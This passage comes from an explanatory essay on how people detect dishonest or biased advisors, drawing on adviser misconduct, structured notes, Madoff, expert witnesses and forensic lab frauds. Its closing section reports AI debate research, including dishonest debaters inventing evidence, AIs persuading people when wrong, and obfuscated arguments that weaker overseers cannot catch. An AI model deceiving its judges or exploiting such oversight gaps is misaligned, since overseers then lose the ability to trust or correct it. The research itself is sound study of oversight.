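About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct. According to an earlier draft of the study, 44% of those who lose their jobs find another in financial services, so roughly seven in ten offenders keep their jobs or return to the industry.

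The draft also reports that advisers with a record of misconduct are five times as likely to commit new misconduct as the average adviser. If they make up 7% of advisers, they account for about 35% of new misconduct. A client who avoided all of them would reduce the risk of misconduct by about 30%. Checking an adviser's record is worthwhile, but most new misconduct would still come from advisers with clean records.

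Adviser misconduct was concentrated at firms that serve ordinary savers, and in counties with less educated, elderly and high-income populations. Egan and colleagues argue that some firms specialise in misconduct and target unsophisticated customers, while others use a clean reputation to attract sophisticated ones. On this account, customers' financial sophistication matters more than the complexity of any particular product.

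The county figures cannot settle the question, because firms may sell more complex products to wealthy retired people than to others. Differences in reporting may also distort the comparison. If less educated clients notice misconduct less often, the true gap between counties is larger than the recorded one. If wealthy clients are quicker to complain when they lose money, their complaints account for some of the recorded gap.

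### Undercover clients

By posing as clients, researchers can study financial advice without waiting for a complaint. In *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained visitors to financial advisers and gave the visitors different investment portfolios to present. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that suited the advisers, such as chasing funds that had recently done well, while others, such as a portfolio of index funds with very low fees, did not suit them.

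The advisers generally failed to correct their clients' mistakes, and often reinforced mistakes that benefited the advisers. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio.

A client with a few index funds is in a fairly simple situation and can look up the extra fee. Self-serving advice is therefore common even where complexity does little to hide it. But some advisers may have believed that active managers would produce high enough returns to justify their fees. The visits also do not show how many real clients would have noticed the problem, because the visitors had been trained for the task.

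In a statement to a House of Representatives committee, Schoar described how clients' lack of knowledge can also hurt honest advisers. If clients cannot recognise exaggerated claims, advisers who make them can lure business away from those who do not.

### High headline rates

Banks can choose how complex to make an investment, much as the participants in *Complex Disclosure* chose how complex to make a report. In *Catering to investors through product complexity*, Célérier and Vallée (2016) studied structured products that banks sold to European households. Banks build these products from other investments, and the return depends on a formula, such as "8% a year unless one of these three shares falls by 40%".

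Célérier and Vallée measured complexity by analysing the text of 55,000 of these formulas from products issued between 2002 and 2010. A formula with more conditions gives the buyer more scenarios to work through, so their measure is closest to branching. They found that complexity increased over the period and that more complex products tended to be riskier and to have higher *headline rates*, the returns that banks advertise.

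An invented example shows how a note's headline rate can rise while its average return falls. A one-year note costs $1,000 and pays 10%, but repays the buyer in a company's shares if their price falls far enough. The buyer has an 80% chance of ending up with $1,100 and a 20% chance of ending up with $700, so the average return is 2%. The bank then adds two more companies, so that any of the three can trigger the loss, and raises the headline rate to 11%. The new note looks more generous and is harder to value, but if the chance of ending up with $700 rises to 25%, the average return falls to 0.75%.

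In an earlier draft, Célérier and Vallée reported that more complex products were more profitable for banks, performed worse afterwards and more often exposed buyers to losing their whole investment. The poor performance alone is weak evidence, because the period included a financial crisis, when risky products do badly. The banks' higher profits are harder to explain by bad luck.

These are correlations, and some buyers may have understood the risk and wanted it anyway. Célérier and Vallée also did not test whether buyers felt misled. Still, the pattern matches Salant and Spenkuch's prediction from chess that sellers gain by presenting bad products in a complicated way. It also goes beyond the planted bad loans in Arora and colleagues' model, since here buyers could see the formula and only had to work out its value.

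Sometimes simple arithmetic would have been enough to spot a bad deal. InvestmentNews' *Paging P.T. Barnum* reports that the fees on some notes exceeded the most that a buyer could earn. This can happen when the bank advertises a yearly rate on a short investment. For example, a three-month note advertised at 8% a year pays only 2% in total, so a 2.25% fee would exceed the whole return.

### Two versions of the same bond

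It is usually hard to prove that a broker recommended the wrong investment, because a riskier investment may suit some clients. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, avoided this difficulty by studying *dominated* bonds. A bond is dominated if another bond is identical but cheaper, which makes the dominated bond worse for every buyer.

The bonds were one-year reverse convertibles sold in the United States between 2008 and 2012, the kind of note in the invented example. According to a summary of the study by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2020), the bank that issued the bond paid the broker's commission. Egan found that brokers typically earned twice as much for selling the dominated version. In a 2014 draft, he put the difference at 1.12 percentage points, or $112 on a $10,000 sale, and reported that investors bought more of the expensive bonds than of the cheap ones.

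The two bonds have the same formula, so complexity cannot explain why investors chose the worse one. Ambiguity cannot explain it either, since no expert would prefer to pay more for the same thing. Volatility does not help the broker much, because both bonds rise and fall with the same shares, so anyone who compared them would easily see the difference. But an investor who sees only the bond the broker recommends cannot make that comparison.

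Egan estimates that the cost of searching for alternatives is a major obstacle for investors, and that brokers' incentives worsen its effects. This is some of the clearest evidence from a real market for the rival explanation based on verification cost. Complexity may still contribute indirectly, because people may be less willing to shop around for a product they barely understand. Egan's comparison cannot rule this out, because both bonds in each pair are complex. The market was also substantial, with sales of structured products to American retail investors rising from $34 billion in 2009 to $45 billion in 2010, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC blasts B-Ds over sales of reverse convertibles*.

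### Do booms hide fraud?

Volatility makes it harder to tell good advisors from bad ones. A boom may also help dishonest advisors avoid detection by making nearly everyone look successful and giving investors less reason to check.

Suppose that investing in a sound company earns $20, investing in a fraudulent one loses $20, and checking a company costs $3. An investor who thinks 60% of companies are sound expects checking to prevent an average loss of $8, so they check. An investor who thinks 90% are sound expects it to prevent an average loss of only $2, so they invest without checking. *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007) develops a full model of such decisions, which explains why fraud can peak towards the end of a boom and come to light in the bust that follows. The paper also finds that cheaper monitoring strengthens the link between good times and fraud.

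Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, studied fraud among American companies that filed to sell shares to the public for the first time between 1995 and 2005, a period that included the internet boom and its collapse. Fraud became more likely as investors grew more optimistic about an industry, but less likely when their optimism was extreme. Winton explains in the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism*, "If investors are really optimistic, there's no need to commit fraud." In the late 1990s, for example, many companies sold shares with no revenue.

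These results concern how often companies commit fraud, not whether a particular fraud is harder to detect in a boom. They support the claim that booms encourage fraud, up to a point, and Wang and colleagues found that investors' monitoring was one of the reasons. Their statistical method estimates the chance of committing fraud separately from the chance of getting caught, but such methods depend on assumptions about which factors affect only one of the two.

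Dyck and colleagues also found that known fraud peaked around 2000, when, depending on the measure, 1% to 4% of large companies were committing frauds that later came to light. Part of the peak may reflect better detection, because the frauds under way at that time were the most exposed to the scrutiny that followed Enron.

Fang, Li and colleagues offer another explanation for waves of fraud, which has little to do with optimism. They argue that when regulators concentrate on the most fraudulent companies, other companies can risk being more aggressive. Regulation then synchronizes fraud across companies without eliminating it.

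A downturn does not always expose a fraud. Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker, confessed in December 2008, during a financial crisis. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had received the first serious complaint connected with his investment business in 1992, and the business survived the stock market fall that began in 2000.

### Madoff's missing shares

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. He claimed to use a "split-strike conversion" strategy. This meant buying shares in large American companies, buying options to limit losses if the market fell, and selling options that gave up some of the gains if it rose. Some industry leaders described the strategy as common and unsophisticated, although its name sounds complex.

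The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) examined why the SEC had missed the fraud. Inspector General H. David Kotz summarised the findings for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009). Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints and knew of two critical press articles. One complaint, from 2005, listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations but never confirmed with an independent party that Madoff was trading.

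Several complaints pointed to the steadiness of his returns. As an earlier section explained, investors can recognise suspiciously steady returns much sooner than a suspiciously low average return. In one complaint, a hedge fund manager noted that the returns had shown no correlation with the stock market for over ten years. A portfolio of shares should show some correlation, even with options to limit the gains and losses.

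For the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), outside experts later ran the checks that the SEC could have made. The table combines their results with Kotz's account of what the SEC did at the time.

| Check | Result | What the SEC did |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the central depository how many shares Madoff held | 90,200 shares in 14 companies on one day in 2005, against 35,682,300 in one fund's records | Obtained depository records in 1992, but from Madoff |
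| Compare his reported trades with clients' statements | About 136,850 Oracle shares on one day, against 1,643,600 on one manager's statements | Drafted a letter asking for trading data but never sent it |
| Ask whether he held options on a certain date | He held none | Received this answer and took no further steps |
| Ask the bank that he said cleared his trades | No recent activity in his account | Never contacted the British affiliate that the bank mentioned |

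An investigator can make the first check without understanding options. If one client's records show almost 400 times as many shares as the depository holds for everyone, the records are wrong. Madoff expected the SEC to make this check. Insurance Journal (2009) reports that after he gave the SEC his depository account number in May 2006, he thought it was "game over" and was astonished when nobody followed up.

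Other checks would have been harder. On some days, one fund's entire portfolio was supposedly in US government debt, which Madoff could have held in many places, including foreign institutions outside the SEC's authority. He also said he traded in Europe before the American markets opened. These claims are a real example of branching, since each new place to look adds to an investigator's work. But the SEC could become suspicious without ruling out every possibility. As with the rigged CDOs, one short piece of evidence could prove the deception, even though proving honesty would have taken much longer.

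Only the authorities could easily check Madoff's trading data. The SEC Office of Inspector General notes that his clients and their auditors had no access to it without specific legal authority. Even without proof of fraud, several private firms declined to invest because they doubted that his strategy could produce such returns or that anyone was trading so many options with him. One anonymous investor withdrew more than $5 million and told the SEC that Madoff's company was secretive and refused to disclose anything.

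### Complexity or deference

Complexity played some part in the SEC's failure to detect Madoff's fraud. The examiners were relatively inexperienced and did not understand how Madoff executed and settled his trades. In one examination, they spent months on his strategy and still could not explain his returns.

The investigators did notice that Madoff contradicted himself. He first told them that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". They caught other contradictions and usually resolved them by asking him for an explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*, he attributed his returns in 2006 to a perfect "gut feel" for the market, and the investigators accepted this.

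The SEC examiners may have deferred to Madoff because of his standing. He had served on SEC advisory committees, and one examiner called him "a wonderful storyteller" and a "very captivating speaker", according to a passage of the Inspector General's report that Talking Points Memo quotes. When a colleague hurried away an employee who was talking to the examiners, Madoff told them that her lunch had arrived, though it was three in the afternoon.

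Some examiners also concentrated on the wrong offence, *front-running*, which means trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price changes those orders cause. When they found no sign of it, one examiner guessed Madoff was getting useful information about orders in Europe, and a supervisor later said he could not rule out something else illegal. They thought Madoff might be dishonest but still assumed that his trades existed.

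Ordinary organisational failures also mattered. Two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. Managers moved one team to another project, and it never finished the examination. The other team feared legal trouble if it contacted the funds that invested with him. These failures could have protected a very simple fraud just as well. Kotz found no evidence that financial or personal connections to Madoff had influenced the examinations.

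Investors then deferred to the SEC. Madoff told hesitant investors about the examinations, and the lack of findings reassured them. How much an examination should reassure investors depends on how likely it is to catch a fraud. Suppose an investor is 90% sure that an adviser is honest, and examiners never accuse honest advisers. A clean result should raise the investor's confidence to about 98% if examiners would catch 80% of dishonest advisers, but only to about 90.5% if they would catch 5%. Investors could not know how weak these examinations were.

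The evidence therefore suggests that deference and poor follow-up mattered more than complexity, though hindsight may have influenced this conclusion. The outside experts knew Madoff was guilty when they chose which checks to repeat, and nobody counted how many honest funds had steady returns or secretive managers. Investigating every such fund might have produced many false alarms. This objection applies much less to the depository check, because an honest custodian would not be missing more than 99% of its clients' shares.

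Darren Reynolds, the British Steel adviser whose dishonesty the FCA described in its 2026 notice, escaped detection because the FCA at first had no evidence that he was dishonest. The SEC, by contrast, had warnings about Madoff's business for sixteen years.

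## Evidence from expert testimony

In a trial, the expert witness is the advisor and the jurors are the advisees. They must decide whether to rely on testimony that few of them could check, such as whether a chemical causes cancer. They can't settle their doubts by writing to an outside source, as the SEC could have done with Madoff by writing to the share depository. In American courts each side usually chooses and pays its own experts, so jurors have reason to expect partisanship from the start. The other side's lawyer can cross-examine the expert in front of them, and often calls an opposing expert.

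Courts rarely learn afterwards which expert was right. In 1978, two psychiatrists told a Texas jury that Thomas Barefoot, who had murdered a police officer, would remain a danger to society. As Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* recounts, the jury recommended the death penalty and the state executed Barefoot in 1984, so nobody will ever know whether the prediction was correct. To get around this problem, researchers can either invent a trial and decide what is wrong with the testimony, or study real convictions that DNA tests later overturned.

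### Credentials and technical language

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors a one-hour video of an invented trial. A man claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer at work. A biochemist testified for him and an epidemiologist for the company.

The biochemist spoke either in technical terms, such as "hepatomegaly", or in plain ones, such as "liver disease". His credentials were either outstanding, with degrees from prestigious universities and 45 articles on cancer, or more modest. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the technical and plain versions contained the same information. The company's expert always had outstanding credentials and spoke in technical terms.

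| Biochemist's language | Biochemist's credentials | Jurors who found for the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Outstanding | 91% | 96% |
| Technical | Modest | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Outstanding | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Modest | 83% | 70% |

Jurors believed a biochemist's technical testimony more if he had outstanding credentials. When his testimony was plain, they believed him slightly less if he had those credentials, though that difference could be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors who cannot follow an argument judge the person making it instead.

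The verdicts are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of .001 for the gap between 91% and 64%, but each group had only 12 to 16 people. The percentages correspond to 11 of 12 jurors and about 10 of 16, and the paper's test gives a p-value of about .18 for those numbers. The overall pattern, that credentials help with technical testimony but not with plain testimony, has stronger support, with a p-value of about .04 on the same counts. The jurors' estimates of the cause show this pattern more clearly than their verdicts do.

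A biochemist from a famous university seems to have benefited from being hard to understand. With outstanding credentials, the biochemist persuaded 91% of jurors when testifying in technical language and 64% in plain language. The senders in *Complex Disclosure* also profited from making their reports harder to read.

However, the biochemist was not deceiving anyone in any version, so the experiment shows what jurors relied on but not whether they would have caught a false or slanted claim. It also left out cross-examination and deliberation, either of which might have drawn jurors' attention back to the content.

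### Hired guns

Jurors can also look for signs of a motive. Cooper and Neuhaus (2000), in *Hired Gun Effect*, ran three experiments on how jurors respond to an expert's fee, credentials and history of testifying. Mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who were highly paid for their testimony and testified often. In the third experiment, this effect was stronger when the testimony was technical than when it was plain.

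In the PCB trial, complexity made jurors more impressed by a good university, but here it made jurors more suspicious of a large fee, so it doesn't simply make people credulous. The second result fits the rival view that complexity makes advisees warier of everyone.

How much it helps jurors to distrust highly paid experts depends on how often honest experts also charge high fees. If 60% of slanted experts and 50% of honest ones charged high fees, a juror who distrusted every highly paid expert would have a d′ of only about 0.25 and would wrongly distrust half of the honest experts. Cooper and Neuhaus could not measure how much this distrust helps because they did not give jurors honest and slanted experts to tell apart.

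### Flaws that jurors miss

Other researchers have kept the language the same and varied the quality of the science. In a 2009 experiment, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez gave mock jurors an invented case about sexual harassment at work. An expert described a study of whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, describe its four versions:

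- In the sound version, men saw either sexualised or ordinary advertisements, and a woman who did not know which then interviewed them.
- In the version with no control group, every man saw sexualised advertisements, so there was nothing to compare them with.
- In the version with a *confound*, one woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest. The men might have behaved differently because of the interviewer.
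- In the version with possible experimenter bias, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen.

Jurors rated the study and the expert lower when the control group was missing, but the other two flaws made no difference to their ratings. None of the flaws affected the verdict.

McAuliff and Duckworth repeated the test with 223 people in California, using a case in which a girl accused her stepfather of sexual abuse and the expert testified for the defence about children's memory. Again, jurors marked the expert's study down only when it had no control group. When the control group was missing, publication in a scientific journal made jurors think the defendant more likely to be guilty, even though the study was supposed to help him, so jurors were not simply treating publication as a mark of quality.

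Jurors may notice a missing control group more easily because they only have to ask what the result is being compared with. To find the confound, they have to keep track of who interviewed whom and think of another explanation for the result. This is some evidence that people miss flaws more often when finding them takes more steps of reasoning. But most people have heard of control groups and few have heard of confounds, so a lack of knowledge could produce the same pattern.

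Judges, who decide whether American juries hear an expert, did no better. In a 2000 study, they read about similar testimony in a harassment case. They would have admitted the sound study 17% of the time, the one without a control group 11%, the one with a confound 17% and the one open to experimenter bias 24%. These differences were not statistically significant. In a separate national survey of state judges, only 4% showed they understood what a scientific error rate is.

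*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) tested about 180 people with doctorates and 180 without. Everyone first read a glossary of research terms and passed a quiz on it. They then read short criminal cases, each with a summary of a memory study suggesting that a witness might be wrong.

People with and without doctorates both took sample size into account. On a 100-point scale, those without doctorates trusted studies of about 1,000 people 10 to 16 points more than studies of about 10. Only people with doctorates trusted replications and *meta-analyses*, which combine many studies, more than single studies. Neither group clearly trusted researchers more for registering their plans in advance.

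None of this affected whether participants thought the suspect was guilty. Their guilt ratings stayed near the middle of the scale whether the study had 10 participants or 1,000. An advisee can therefore recognise that evidence is weak and still not take that into account when deciding. The cases may also have hidden a real effect, since someone who already believes that leading questions distort memory doesn't need a large study to be convinced.

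Jurors judge expert testimony better when a lawyer points out its flaws. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) had mock jurors hear two opposing experts, one of whom relied on weak research. Individual jurors were more likely to side with the stronger expert if the cross-examination covered problems in the research as well as the experts' credentials. The lawyer had done the checking for them, which is further evidence that the effort of verification matters, but this helps only if the lawyer finds the flaw.

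None of these experiments directly tests whether complexity lowers sensitivity. Cooper and colleagues varied the complexity of the testimony but not its quality, while McAuliff and colleagues varied its quality but not how technical it sounded. A better experiment would vary both and test whether jurors' ratings of sound and flawed studies differ less when the language is more technical.

### Experts who took a side without noticing

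Jurors who look for a liar may miss a more common problem, which is bias toward the side that hired the expert. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same sex offenders from their case files. A retired lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes and claimed to represent the prosecution or the defence, depending on the expert's group. The experts believed that the work was for a real legal case, and only four guessed that something was wrong.

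The experts used two standard instruments. The PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist scored out of 40, requires judgments such as whether someone is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R, which estimates the risk of another sexual offence, relies more on recorded facts such as age and previous convictions. If bias has more effect when scoring is ambiguous, the two sides' experts should disagree more on the PCL-R than on the Static-99R.

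In the three main cases, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. According to Pacific Standard, if one expert were picked at random from each side, the prosecution expert's score would be more than six points higher 29% of the time. Ordinary scoring error would produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013) reports that the difference was smaller on the Static-99R and was statistically significant in only one of four cases.

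Real cases show the same order. When opposing experts assessed the same offender, their agreement was .64 for an earlier version of the Static-99R and .42 for the PCL-R, where 1 is perfect agreement. But lawyers in real cases can choose experts who already lean their way. Murrie and colleagues assigned experts to sides at random, so such choices cannot explain their result.

It was hard to tell from a single score which side had hired the expert. In one case, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35 and the defence's from about 17 to 34. The largest average gap between the sides was 0.85 standard deviations, so somebody guessing the side from one score would have a d′ of 0.85 and be right about two times in three. Jurors already know who hired the expert, but they have the harder task of working out how far that expert's score is wrong.

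### Bias and deceit

The experts in this experiment don't seem to have been lying. When Murrie and colleagues sent them the results, the experts still thought other people were at risk. Those who worked for public institutions blamed private practitioners, and experienced experts blamed beginners. The gap did not come from a few extreme scores.

Some experts may have slanted their scores deliberately. The lawyer hinted that there might be more work if the consultation went well, and an expert who changed a score to please him would probably not have admitted it. But if most of the bias was sincere, these experts had no hidden goal and gave no signs of lying. Even a juror who was excellent at identifying dishonest experts could then accept the biased scores, unless the juror recognized that the advice itself was bad.

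Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a study by McAuliff and Arter on whether the state of the evidence affects this bias. One hundred experts on children's memory reviewed a police interview with a five-year-old girl for either the prosecution or the defence. In one version the police asked highly suggestive questions, and in the other they did not.

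The experts planned testimony that favoured their own side only when the interview was not highly suggestive (the summary's title states the reverse). When the interview was highly suggestive, and so plainly bad, experts for both sides concentrated on its faults. This fits the idea that bias needs some room for interpretation. However, the less suggestive interview was fairly good rather than an even mix of strengths and faults, so the study doesn't show what happens when the evidence is most ambiguous.

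People who read the experts' planned testimony could tell it was slanted, even without knowing who had hired the experts. The slant was in the points the experts chose to emphasise. Their overall ratings of the interview and of the girl's accuracy did not depend on which side had hired them. A reader can notice that most of the points in a list favour one side, but cannot check a final rating on its own in the same way.

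Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found much the same in Germany with 159 psychologists and psychology students. Those working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against an alleged victim's account than those working for her side did, but the two groups rated her credibility about equally. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier experiment, however, in which letters from opposing sides did not influence the people acting as experts.

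A structured instrument can also shift the ambiguity from scoring to interpretation. A Static-99R score means little until an expert compares it with a reference group of offenders, and the expert can choose from more than one group. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey of 109 experts whose choices about how to report the score tended to follow the side they usually worked for. Two experts can therefore agree on the score and still give a jury different impressions of the risk.

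### Invalid testimony against innocent people

DNA tests sometimes show after trial that a convicted person was innocent, which gives researchers proof that courts usually lack. For *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (2009), Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld read the trial transcripts of 137 people who were convicted after a forensic analyst testified against them and were later cleared by DNA. In 82 of the trials, or 60%, an analyst for the prosecution drew conclusions that misstated the scientific data or were not supported by any data. These trials involved 72 analysts from 25 states, so a few rogue experts cannot account for the result.

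Many of the errors concerned blood types, which laboratories used before DNA testing. Suppose, for example, that a swab from a rape victim shows type B, the defendant is type B and so are 10% of men. An analyst tells the jury that the attacker belongs to that 10%. But if the victim is also type B, her own fluids could explain the result and hide the attacker's type, so the test cannot rule out any man.

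A juror needs only one more fact, the victim's blood type, to see the problem. The reasoning is short once explained, but someone who doesn't know that one sample can mask another has no reason to ask for the blood type. Garrett and Neufeld found that defence lawyers rarely challenged the invalid claims in cross-examination and rarely had an expert of their own.

The 60% figure cannot be generalized to all forensic testimony, because every trial in the study ended in the conviction of an innocent person, and bad testimony probably made such convictions more likely. Garrett and Neufeld also had no comparison group of guilty defendants. The transcripts do not show whether the analysts who made invalid claims were dishonest. Some may have known that they were overstating the evidence, while others may have repeated what their laboratory had taught them.

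### A drug chemist in Massachusetts

Annie Dookhan worked as a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston from 2003 to 2012, and her results helped convict thousands of people. She admitted that she had identified some samples by looking at them instead of testing them, and that she had sometimes tampered with samples to get a positive result. She pleaded guilty in 2013, and a judge sentenced her to three to five years in prison. In 2017, Massachusetts dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases that had relied on her work.

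The tests were routine, and any chemist in the laboratory could have repeated them. Dookhan's guesses were hard to notice partly because most samples really were drugs. Suppose the police are right about 95% of the samples they send in. A chemist who tests nothing and always agrees with the police will also be right 95% of the time. But a colleague who retested 50 of the samples without knowing the first results would have a 92% chance of finding at least one error.

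Colleagues became suspicious because Dookhan reported far more tests than anyone else, but supervisors took her output as a sign of hard work. In June 2011, the laboratory discovered that she had removed 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out and had forged a colleague's initials to hide this. Even then, managers played down what she had done. The full fraud emerged only in 2012, after the state police took over the laboratory and questioned its chemists.

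### A DNA analyst in Colorado

Yvonne "Missy" Woods tested DNA for the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI) for almost three decades. In June 2026, she pleaded guilty to cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant. Prosecutors dropped 100 other counts (Gionet and McRae, *Former Colorado DNA analyst pleads guilty to manipulating data*, 2026). In September, a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison on the first count, with the other three sentences running at the same time (CBS News, *Former Colorado DNA analyst guilty of manipulating data sentenced to prison*, 2026).

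The CBI reviewed more than 1,000 of her cases, dating from 1994 to 2023, and the district attorney said her crimes had "spanned decades". According to Gionet and McRae, investigators alleged that she left samples out of tests and sometimes repeated a test until it showed what she wanted. Investigators also alleged that she deleted values in more than 30 sexual assault cases. In some reports, she stated that there was no male DNA when there was some, or when possible contamination meant she should have tested again.

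The Colorado DNA analyst apparently wanted to save time. Associated Press' *Former Colorado analyst pleads guilty in DNA testing scandal* (2026) says she was accused of manipulating and omitting data to speed up the work. A false report that no male DNA was found could easily help a guilty man, so a defence lawyer who suspected a police analyst of favouring the prosecution would have looked for the wrong kind of dishonesty. Some of the SEC's examiners made a similar mistake when they searched Madoff's records for front-running.

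Woods's work also affected people who had gone to prison. A Colorado court released Michael Clark in April 2025, after he served 12 years for a 1994 murder that he always denied committing. His lawyers argued that Woods had mishandled DNA evidence in his case, though the local district attorney has said this was not the only problem with the conviction.

Colleagues questioned Woods's work in 2014 and again in 2018, when the CBI took her off casework and later let her return. The case that ended her career came to light in September 2023, when an intern working on a research project noticed data missing from one of her old files.

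### Complexity, trust or missing checks

Technical complexity did help both women once their results reached court. Few jurors or lawyers can read the raw data from a DNA test. A defence expert might have been able to, but only with the complete files, because even a skilled expert can't recover values that a report omits. In Woods's case, the missing information was a greater obstacle to detection than the difficulty of the science.

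Complexity cannot explain why the laboratories took so long to stop Dookhan and Woods. Their colleagues were about as skilled as they were, did the same work every day, and had the equipment to repeat their tests. Some colleagues noticed that something was wrong, but managers trusted Dookhan, a productive chemist, and Woods, an experienced analyst, more than they trusted the warnings.

The managers had some reason to trust fast workers, since most are honest and investigating all of them would raise many false alarms. But instead of relying on reputation, the managers could have had someone retest a random selection of everyone's samples, and compared the original data with the reports, without accusing anybody. The intern in Colorado found the gap in Woods's data without setting out to catch her.

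## Safeguards that have been tested

Many safeguards, unlike random retesting, work by making people more suspicious of honest and dishonest advisors alike. In the opening section's example, if a warning turned the even-handed advisee into the suspicious one, the advisee would catch 24 more dishonest advisors in every 100 but would also accuse 38 more honest ones. A safeguard is more useful if it helps people tell honest advisors from dishonest ones, or limits the harm even when nobody notices the deception.

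### Opposing experts

The US Supreme Court has called opposing experts an effective safeguard against bad science in court. In *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, Levett notes that even an opposing expert who addresses the first expert's methods may not help jurors judge those methods.

In one test, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence. The expert's research was sound in some versions and flawed in others. Some jurors also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version discussed the defence expert's methods. Jurors who read the prosecution expert's testimony convicted more often, whether the defence's research was sound or flawed. The opposing testimony made them sceptical of all expert testimony rather than better at recognising bad research.

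Another experiment, with 155 mock jurors, seems more encouraging. A forensic witness made invalid claims about hair evidence, and jurors acquitted more often when a defence expert explained the limits of those claims. Instructions from the judge had no effect on verdicts. But every juror read invalid testimony, so the experiment can't show whether the defence expert would have discredited valid testimony as easily.

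### AI debates with human judges

In a debate between two AI systems, one side is usually right and the other wrong. A judge who only becomes more suspicious of both sides will not be more accurate, so if accuracy improves, the judge has become better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about short stories they had not read. Two AI models that had read the story argued for different answers. People were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the answers. They did better with a debate than with a *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

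Khan and colleagues also used AI models as judges. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, but making the consultants more persuasive reduced it. A skilled advisor is therefore less dangerous if an equally skilled opponent can reply.

However, a software tool confirmed which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could have invented another version of events. Debate may therefore have succeeded partly because the tool made quotations easy to check.

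Later experiments used questions about which people may already hold false beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Average accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but changed from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy with a single AI.

| | Agreed with the AI's position before talking to it | Agreed afterwards |
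|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 62% | 84% |
| The AI was wrong | 39% | 63% |

The single AI persuaded about as many people when it was wrong as when it was right. People who already had the correct answer abandoned it about half the time when the AI argued against it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates about little-known developments in science and technology, with 507 people across five experiments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after a consultancy. However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had only made people unsure enough to guess. The final scores correspond to 53 of 92 people after a debate and 39 of 80 after a consultancy, and chance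 would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

Combining several people's judgments helped more. When small groups voted after reading a debate, their accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate with other people added nothing, so collecting independent votes may be better than holding a meeting. AI judges benefited less reliably than people, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% before the debates to 79% afterwards.

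None of these experiments shows that debate still works when the skill gap is very large. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes 2025 research on four games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one. Of these games, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four as the overseen AI grew stronger. The debates with human judges were also short, so they provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments, in which an honest debater knows that something is wrong but cannot find the flaw.

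### Advice from several AIs

An advisee could ask several AI advisors separately and see whether they agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this with simple prediction programs that were each right 70% of the time. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered once, saw advice from one, three or five programs, and answered again.

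In two of the three tasks, three AIs helped more than one did. In the income task, for example, average accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Five AIs gave no further improvement.

Participants followed the AIs much more when the AIs all agreed. The table shows how often participants in the three-AI groups switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

| Task | All three agreed and were right | All three agreed and were wrong | Two of three agreed and were right | Two of three agreed and were wrong |
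|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

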